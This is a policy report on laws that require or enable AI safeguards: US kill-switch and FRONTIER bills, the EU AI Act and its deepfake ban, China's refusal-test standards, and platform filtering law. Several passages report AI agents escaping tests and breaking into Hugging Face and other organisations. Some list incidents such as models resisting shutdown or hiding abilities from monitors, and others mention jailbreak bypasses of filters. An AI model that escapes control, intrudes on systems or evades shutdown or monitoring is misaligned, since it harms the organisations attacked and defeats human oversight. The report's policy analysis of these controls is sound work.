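No state law now in force appears to require frontier developers to run a specified safeguard. The closest are laws on companion chatbots, AI systems that can keep up something like a friendship over many conversations. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both forbid companies to offer such a chatbot without a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referral to a crisis service such as a hotline.

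California also requires operators to publish the protocol and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

These laws specify a danger and part of the response, but let the company decide how to detect the danger, whether with a list of phrases, a classifier or a specially trained model. They apply to the company that offers the chatbot to the public. If that company is an app builder, the model provider behind the API has no duty under them. A legislature could write a similar rule for weapons questions, but there is no obvious counterpart to the hotline, and wrongly refusing a chemist's question does more harm than showing someone a hotline number they don't need.

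California's vetoed SB 1047, which also contained the cloud duties, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. CSIS calls this one of the bill's most controversial provisions and finds no equivalent in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, which would require AI companies to have a "kill switch". They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill because no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems.

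The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets two main tests for coverage. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, such as through an API or a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is a little below California's threshold, but the FLOP equivalent of $100 million would rise as computing gets cheaper.

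If the revenue test applies to each model separately, every new model would be exempt until the year after its release, because it had no revenue the year before. Regulators could avoid this by combining the revenue from all of a company's large models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The bill also covers companies that operate a system incorporating someone else's model, so a cloud marketplace such as Bedrock would be covered if it earned enough from the model.

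Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, end all access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. CISA would write the detailed rules, also within 90 days. It would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version, as Anthropic does when Fable 5's filters block a request. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

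A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The term includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

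The bill's definition of loss of control sets no minimum level of harm. An AI agent that deleted a hospital's files against instructions might meet it, but so might one that only tried to, so companies could end up reporting many small failures. Events during "structured testing" do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore miss incidents like this breach, which preceded it, unless the test is considered over once the agent leaves the controlled environment.

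After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and usage records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for violating the bill and $20 million a day for defying an order. Minor or technical violations would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days.

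### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, introduced on the same day by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, combines a shutdown power with the duties in the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties as the company grows. Spending and revenue over the previous three years both count toward the company's size.

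| Developer | Extra threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

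The verifiers, called independent verification organisations, would have to decide whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is much harder to judge than whether the developer kept its promises, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

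The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order could apply to particular users or channels, or depend on whether "specified safeguards" are present. For example, Commerce might forbid a company to offer a model unless a certain classifier was running. This is the closest either bill comes to letting the government prescribe a filter, though only in an emergency and for a limited time.

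An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer in offering the model. That should include a host such as Amazon, which could otherwise keep running its own copy. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on the restricted model's answers. It would probably not bind someone who had already downloaded open weights and was acting independently.

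### Who gives the order, what it stops, and when

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who activates them, what they shut off, and when using them is justified. The two bills answer these questions differently.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
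| What the order can stop | The running model, all access to it, or particular accounts and patterns of use | Development, release or internal use, in whole or in part |
| When | After a covered incident has occurred | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| How long it lasts | No fixed limit | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
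| How the company can object | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days; appeals court within 60 days of the order | Hearing at Commerce; courts review only final orders, except on constitutional claims |
| Penalty for defiance | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; up to ten years in prison if wilful |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident that has already happened. Officials could not act merely because a model had become good at designing pathogens. Some of the listed incidents, such as a model resisting shutdown, involve no harm, so an order could still come before any harm occurred.

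The June 2026 order against Fable 5 shows how the bills differ. Homeland Security probably could not have acted under Lieu's bill, because the bypass had not killed anyone or let the model escape control. Commerce could have acted under the FRONTIER Act if it had determined, at least preliminarily, that the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, but that determination would have been hard to defend on the published evidence. Commerce would also normally have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the fault before acting.

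Even so, Anthropic might not have had its case heard by a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and Commerce then has 30 days to decide. Until the order is final, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. Fable 5 was back in service well before those deadlines would have passed. But Anthropic would have received the government's evidence, which it did not get in June, and Commerce would have had the burden of proof.

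The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block an export letter sent on that ground. But Commerce might argue that the clause did not apply because the department was worried instead about hostile intelligence services obtaining the technology, as its explanation in June partly suggested. The clause would also exclude any other power of this kind unless the law granting that power expressly refers to the clause, which Lieu's Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company could plausibly contest Homeland Security's power to order some shutdowns.

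### Mandatory vetting before release

Neither bill requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues for such a requirement. Cars, medicines and nuclear technology all go through review before they reach the public, and he thinks frontier models should too. An independent body would decide whether a model is safe to release, and the developer could not release it if the body decided it was unsafe.

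Sexton would accept either CAISI or licensed private verifiers as the reviewer. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but might be slow, and a future White House could abuse its control over releases. Private verifiers would be further from politics, but the companies they judged would pay them. Either way, he wants CAISI's budget raised to at least $100 million a year.

The text of the FRONTIER Act supports his criticism. The developer still decides whether to release a model, and a verifier that reports every six months may not assess it until after launch. But the bill does come close to vetting in one respect, because Commerce could demand an extra assessment after a major change and restrict a model still in development.

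The best argument against compulsory vetting is probably delay. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and its successor at the beginning of September, so a one-month review would have taken about a third of the time between them. Defenders would also have waited longer for a model that finds software flaws. Sexton would address this by giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, similar to what Anthropic already does with Mythos. A review would still need a published standard for what counts as failing, and the bypass results so far suggest that failing every model with a universal bypass would block almost all of them.

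Other proposals vary widely in strength. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's plan for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a process for testing and verifying models. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, which some current systems arguably already have.

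### The dispute over displacing state law

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, which would have preempted, or overridden, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, also objected, calling federal preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

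In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance. Supporters worry more about conflicting rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes the Democrat Scott Peters, who prefers uniform standards to a different set in each state. The state laws passed so far are similar enough that the burden of complying with all of them looks modest, although their reporting deadlines and audit duties already differ.

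The July bill narrowed the clause and dropped its time limit. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The word "new" does not appear to protect existing laws, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. Laws that protect minors and rules on how businesses use AI would survive. The crisis protocols for companion chatbots would probably survive too, since they do not concern catastrophic risk.

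The clause does not mention filters or shutdown switches. If a state replaced its transparency law with a duty to run a weapons classifier, it might therefore be able to keep that duty, even though the bill is meant to spare developers a patchwork of state laws. The clause would more clearly block a state licensing scheme that depended on outside certification.

Lieu accepts that federal law can displace weaker state rules but wants it to leave stronger ones alone. Trahan has since moved towards this position, publishing an outline on 19 November that would preserve more protective state laws. This would presumably let Illinois keep an audit duty stricter than the federal one. The administration has meanwhile tried to restrain the states without Congress. According to CSIS, an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue over state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal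 funds. The order puts pressure on states but does not itself repeal their laws.

### The bills after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both bills will have to be reintroduced if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

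The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the session ends. The bill had eleven cosponsors by early October, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9917*.

The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte because he had not agreed to the changes. By 26 November she had released only the outline.

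AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus as of 4 December on preemption or on which ideas could become law. The new majority will not be able to settle this alone, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. President Trump prefers companies to police themselves, so a bill that keeps Republican support has a better chance. Trahan's change on state law may lose her some of that support.

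## Safeguards required by law in the European Union and China

The European Union and China already have the kind of powers that Congress is still debating. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the dangers they pose, and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, restrict or recall a model. Chinese rules are far more specific. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is expected to keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and to show that its model refuses at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions.

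### The duty to mitigate systemic risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold are presumed to be in this group unless the developer rebuts the presumption, and that the Commission can designate others. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines systemic risk as a danger specific to the most advanced models that has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain".

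*Article 55* of the Act requires the developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" that may come from a model's development, release or use. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The article does not specify a filter or set a limit on the remaining risk, so a developer can't tell from the text alone whether a safeguard that an expert defeats in six hours is good enough.

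The duty falls on the model provider, not on a cloud marketplace that only runs a copy. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Publishing the weights does not exempt a provider from the extra duties for models with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

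### How the Code of Practice fills in the duty

The EU's main guide to the duty is a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, each developer writes a framework that sets, in advance, levels of risk and the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Developers always have to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and assess it again, or hold the model back.

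The chapter gives examples of suitable safeguards. They include:

- filtering the training data;
- monitoring and filtering what users send and what the model answers;
- training the model to refuse;
- staging access, for instance by opening the API to vetted users first and to others once monitoring shows that this is safe;
- keeping the weights private, at least at first.

Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is staged access of this kind. A developer may choose other measures, but any it chooses must withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks. The Code sets no minimum time or success rate for those attacks.

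Signing the Code is optional, but under *Article 55* developers that don't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaching the Code itself, although a signatory that ignored its own framework would struggle to argue that it had mitigated the risk some other way.

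This goes further than the American state laws, because the Commission can also find a developer's plan too weak, even if the developer followed it.

### The power to restrict or recall a model

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's guide to the AI Act, sets out what the Commission may ask of a model provider "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may ask the provider to comply with the general duties on documentation and copyright, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also ask for safeguards against a systemic risk, but only after its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

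Oddly, the condition about a prior evaluation applies to the request for safeguards, while the more drastic request to withdraw a model has no separate condition. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU measures must be proportionate.

Although the article uses the word "request", a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Providers also have procedural rights borrowed from EU product law, according to the recital reproduced by Springlex. In the EU, a dispute like the one over Fable 5 would therefore normally begin with a hearing rather than a letter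 that took effect in 90 minutes, but the process could be too slow to stop attackers already using a bypass.

The article addresses only the provider, so if the Commission asked Anthropic to withdraw a model, Anthropic would have to get Amazon to switch off the copies on Bedrock.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and made its first requests for information under them on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, outside evaluation, and how providers monitor use after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and the Commission can fine companies for false or incomplete answers.

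The hardest case so far concerns the AI agents that broke out of tests over the summer, when OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's broke into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) dates the replies to 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

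The companies have a serious defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. This exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent's escape from a laboratory does not obviously count as such a trial.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who reads the rules differently. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it expressly covers risks from a model's development. That wording would mean little if the rules never applied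 to what a developer did before release.

The exemption for work before release is also much harder to invoke if the escaped model was already on sale when the test took place. For an unreleased model, Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating the escape as evidence that the company had assessed its risks badly. No court has ruled on any of this. As of early December, the Commission had not publicly used Article 93 to demand a safeguard or a model's withdrawal.

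### The Grok scandal

The EU's most specific rule on safeguards came from a scandal over AI-generated sexual images. In late December 2025, xAI added picture editing to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and users could ask it to undress a woman in a photograph. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reported an estimate of at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January, some of which regulators said showed minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

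X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. In mid-January, it said it had blocked all users from using Grok to edit real people into revealing clothes. The company made this change within two weeks, which suggests that the safeguard had been feasible all along, though journalists soon reported ways around it.

Regulators relied on existing laws. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under Britain's online safety law on 12 January, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter the same week. On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

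That law has a gap in cases like this one. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) notes that it mainly addresses how such images spread on platforms. An image made with a standalone app and sent to a classmate may never reach a platform that has to assess the risk. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the new ban, told Euronews (2026) that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here" and wanted the ban to cover the tool itself.

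### The ban on systems that make abusive images

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The EU agreed on the ban in May 2026 as part of a wider revision of the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December.

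Read literally, this would outlaw almost every capable image generator, since nearly all can be tricked. A further paragraph therefore limits the ban on providers selling or launching a system to two situations.

The first is where such material is "the intended purpose of the AI system". The second requires two things. The system's design or abilities must make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

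A provider of a general-purpose image generator therefore satisfies the test if it has adequate safeguards, even if a determined user occasionally gets past them. A provider whose product is designed to undress people in images without their consent cannot satisfy the test this way. The table applies the test to some examples.

| System | Is the provider in breach? |
|---|---|
| An app marketed for undressing people in photographs without their consent | Yes, whatever filters it has |
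| A general image generator with weak filters that a simple rewording defeats | Yes |
| The same generator with current best-practice filters and quick repairs | No |
| The same generator after a skilled user has retrained its weights to remove refusals | Probably not, because this takes significant technical modification |
| A tool for adult performers that reliably records their consent | No |

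The regulation's introductory recitals list safeguards that a provider can choose from, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, prompt filters, classifiers, limits on use, abuse detection and a complaints channel. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This standard is weaker than the article's requirement to "reliably prevent" the material, and recitals explain a law but do not override it. For example, a filter that stopped 99% of 100,000 daily attempts would greatly reduce the likelihood but still let through about 1,000 images a day, and a court could reasonably doubt that this is reliable prevention.

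The duty also continues after launch. A filter that was adequate at first may become inadequate when attackers publish a new way to bypass it or competitors adopt a better classifier.

#### Builders, open models and testers

The ban applies to the provider of an AI system, which is whoever puts the finished product on the market under its own name. An app builder that sends its users' requests to another company's image model is therefore a provider and needs its own safeguards. It can filter prompts and outputs, but it depends on the model provider to clean the training data or retrain the model. A model provider that also sells a finished service, as xAI does with Grok, is responsible for all of these safeguards.

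Releasing a model as open source does not exempt its developer here either. Because the developer cannot repair copies that others have downloaded, under the recitals it has to take only the corrective steps that are reasonable given how it released the model.

The ban applies mainly to businesses and other professional users who make such images with AI, although Euronews described it as covering users in general. The Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional activity, so national criminal law would apply instead to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate.

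A developer that tests whether its model can generate child abuse material may commit a crime if the model produces it. The regulation allows tests that national law permits, but each member state has to grant that permission.

#### The limits of the ban and its first days

The ban does not cover every image that caused the scandal. Grok had made fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The regulation excludes realistic images that show no uncovered intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so a bikini picture would normally be lawful under the AI Act.

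EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harm is real but calls the ban rushed and says it went through the wrong process, because the Act already provides for regular reviews of its list of banned practices. It also objects that companies can still export banned systems from the EU. The Commission's review found that the old list did not cover such systems, according to *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a summary on a Portuguese government site, but lawmakers had already agreed on the ban by then.

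Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for breaching Article 55. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or embeds in a very large platform, and Grok on X appears to meet both conditions. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day of the ban, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply before they know how it will interpret "adequate".

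A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban took effect, according to a Politico report relayed by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to make such images harder to produce and to force large companies to think more about protection. It will probably have much less effect on an anonymous site hosted outside Europe, which has no reputation or European assets to lose.

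### China's rules for generative AI

China regulated chatbots earlier than the European Union, through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not research or internal business use.

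The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the state, harms the national image or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or otherwise adjust the model, and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn the user, limit functions or cut off access, and keep records.

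A service that can influence public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots, also needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. Companies treat completing these steps as permission to launch. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials tested models with their own questions, sometimes at the company's office, and that one Hangzhou company failed its first attempt and was given no clear explanation.

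#### The keyword lists and pass marks

A technical document from February 2024 described how companies should carry out the assessment, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over its main requirements in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies need the assessment to file, so they cannot realistically ignore the standard.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. Companies must build their own keyword list and banks of test questions that cover these risks, keep them up to date, and pass the following tests.

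| What the company tests | Minimum size of the list or bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords for filtering | 10,000 terms | None | None |
| Training data, checked by people | Not applicable | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
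| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

In the refusal test, the model may answer no more than 15 of the 300 forbidden questions. The test in the last row stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, so the model also cannot refuse every question that mentions China.

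The samples are small enough that a model can pass by luck. A model that would refuse 93% of the whole bank falls short of the standard, but it has about a 10% chance of passing on any one random sample of 300 questions. A company that could draw a new sample after each failure would probably pass eventually. Companies also write their own questions, so they have a reason to choose ones the model handles well. Separate tests by officials partly correct for this.

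#### Companies that build on another's API

China puts duties on both companies when one builds on the other's model. The 2023 measures define a provider to include anyone who offers generative AI through an API, so the model provider cannot pass responsibility to the app builder. The builder is also a provider if its app serves the public.

The procedure is lighter, however, for a builder that calls a model already filed nationally. It generally needs only to register with the provincial branch of the regulator, and it must display the model's name and filing number. The CAC counted 302 filed services and 105 registered applications by the end of 2024. Under the 2024 technical document, builders were to use only filed foundation models, which in effect excluded foreign APIs such as OpenAI's from public Chinese apps. A dangerous request to an app may therefore meet both the builder's filters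 and the model provider's, and a regulator can hold either company responsible if both fail.

### What Chinese models refuse

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and Western models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often inaccurate. The study does not show how much of this is due to China's rules on AI, because some of it could come from training on an internet that the state had already censored.

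Such figures depend heavily on which questions are asked. Promptfoo, an American maker of AI testing tools, wrote 1,360 prompts on topics it expected to be sensitive in China, and in January 2025 found that DeepSeek's R1 refused about 85% of them. Neither result means that the model broke the standard's 5% cap on refusals, because the cap applies only to questions the model's provider has classed as harmless.

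Fudan University in Shanghai measured how well models kept to the official line under difficult questioning. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance's model scored highest, with 66.4% of its answers compliant, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7.1%. The official pass mark for answers is 90%, but the official questions are presumably easier.

Some of the censorship happens outside the model. Wired found in tests in early 2025 that DeepSeek's own app could begin an answer on a forbidden subject and then delete it. Copies of the model run on an American host or a private computer lacked this filter but still gave slanted answers, because the political training had shaped the model's weights.

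Training a model to refuse political questions does not make it refuse dangerous ones. CAISI, the US government's testing body, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI has an interest in making American models look good, and testing open-weight models does not cover any filter that DeepSeek adds to its own service. Still, the gap is very large, and the standard helps to explain it. The 2024 document mentioned malicious software and biological and chemical weapons as longer-term concerns, but set no separate question bank or pass mark for them.

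### An adequate result or a fixed pass mark

The EU requires companies to achieve a result and judges afterwards whether they did enough, while China specifies which tools they must install and what score they must reach before launch. A small company in China therefore knows in advance that it needs a list of 10,000 keywords and that its model must refuse at least 285 of 300 test prompts. In the EU, safeguards must be "adequate", and a small company may have to hire lawyers and testers to find out what that means.

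The Chinese method is also easier to inspect, but a keyword list is crude. It blocks a historian who uses a banned phrase and misses an attacker who describes the same thing in other words. The European wording lets a developer replace such a list with a better classifier without waiting for officials to revise a standard.

The Chinese standard is better drafted than the European rules in one respect, because it caps wrongful refusals at 5% of harmless requests. Neither Article 55 nor the December ban limits how many harmless requests a provider may block. A European provider that fears a fine of 7% of its turnover has good reason to block doubtful requests, and only customer complaints discourage it from doing so. But 5% is far too high a cap for ordinary traffic. It would allow a service that receives 10 million harmless requests a day to refuse 500,000 of them, and it is a hundred times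 the rate of wrongful refusals by Anthropic's newest published filter.

The pass marks themselves are not tied to socialism. A government could require a model to refuse 99% of a set of weapons questions and no more than 0.1% of ordinary chemistry questions, with no political content in the test. The difficulty is deciding who writes the questions and who may see them. Developers can train their models to pass a public test without making them any safer, but if the questions are secret, outsiders cannot check that they cover only weapons. A test that requires models to refuse requests for nerve gas could also require them to refuse questions about Tiananmen Square.

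## Filtering duties of internet intermediaries

Long before AI chatbots, lawmakers had to choose between broad duties and specified filters when they decided what access providers and platforms should do about users' illegal material. American law leaves most filtering to the companies and gives them duties only once they learn of a particular item. EU law forbids governments from making companies monitor everything, but lets courts order them to look for specified material. Britain's regulator can make individual services install approved scanning software, but has not yet used this power.

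### Immunity, notice and reporting in American law

Section 230 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 230), passed in 1996, removed a perverse incentive, created by two court rulings, for online services not to review what their users posted. In 1991, a federal court cleared CompuServe, an online service that did not review what appeared on its forums, of liability for defamation. Four years later, a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy moderated its message boards.

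Section 230 protects companies whether or not they monitor what users post. Courts cannot treat them as the publisher of what someone else posts, and companies can remove objectionable material in good faith without becoming liable for it. If a user posts a lie about a dentist, the dentist can sue the user but generally not the platform, even if the platform knew about the post and left it up. The immunity does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, some sex trafficking claims.

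Copyright has a separate rule, 17 U.S.C. 512. A platform that stores files for users avoids damages for the users' infringements if it promptly removes a file when the copyright owner sends a notice. The uploader can object, and the platform then restores the file within 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. The platform must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. Under section 512(m), it does not have to monitor its service to keep this protection.

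The law on child sexual abuse material, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, also imposes duties only on companies that already know of apparent abuse material. They must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, and a large platform risks a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure to report. The statute expressly does not require anyone to search for the material, which also helps keep companies' voluntary scans outside the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches.

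The number of reports therefore depends heavily on how hard each company chooses to look. In 2023, NCMEC received 267 reports from Apple and more than 30 million from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp together. Apple's customers presumably store some of this material too, but Apple scanned far less.

Congress added a stricter duty in the Take It Down Act of 2025. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove an intimate image, including an AI-generated one, after the person shown makes a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The law still does not require them to look for images that nobody has reported.

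### Access providers after *Cox v. Sony*

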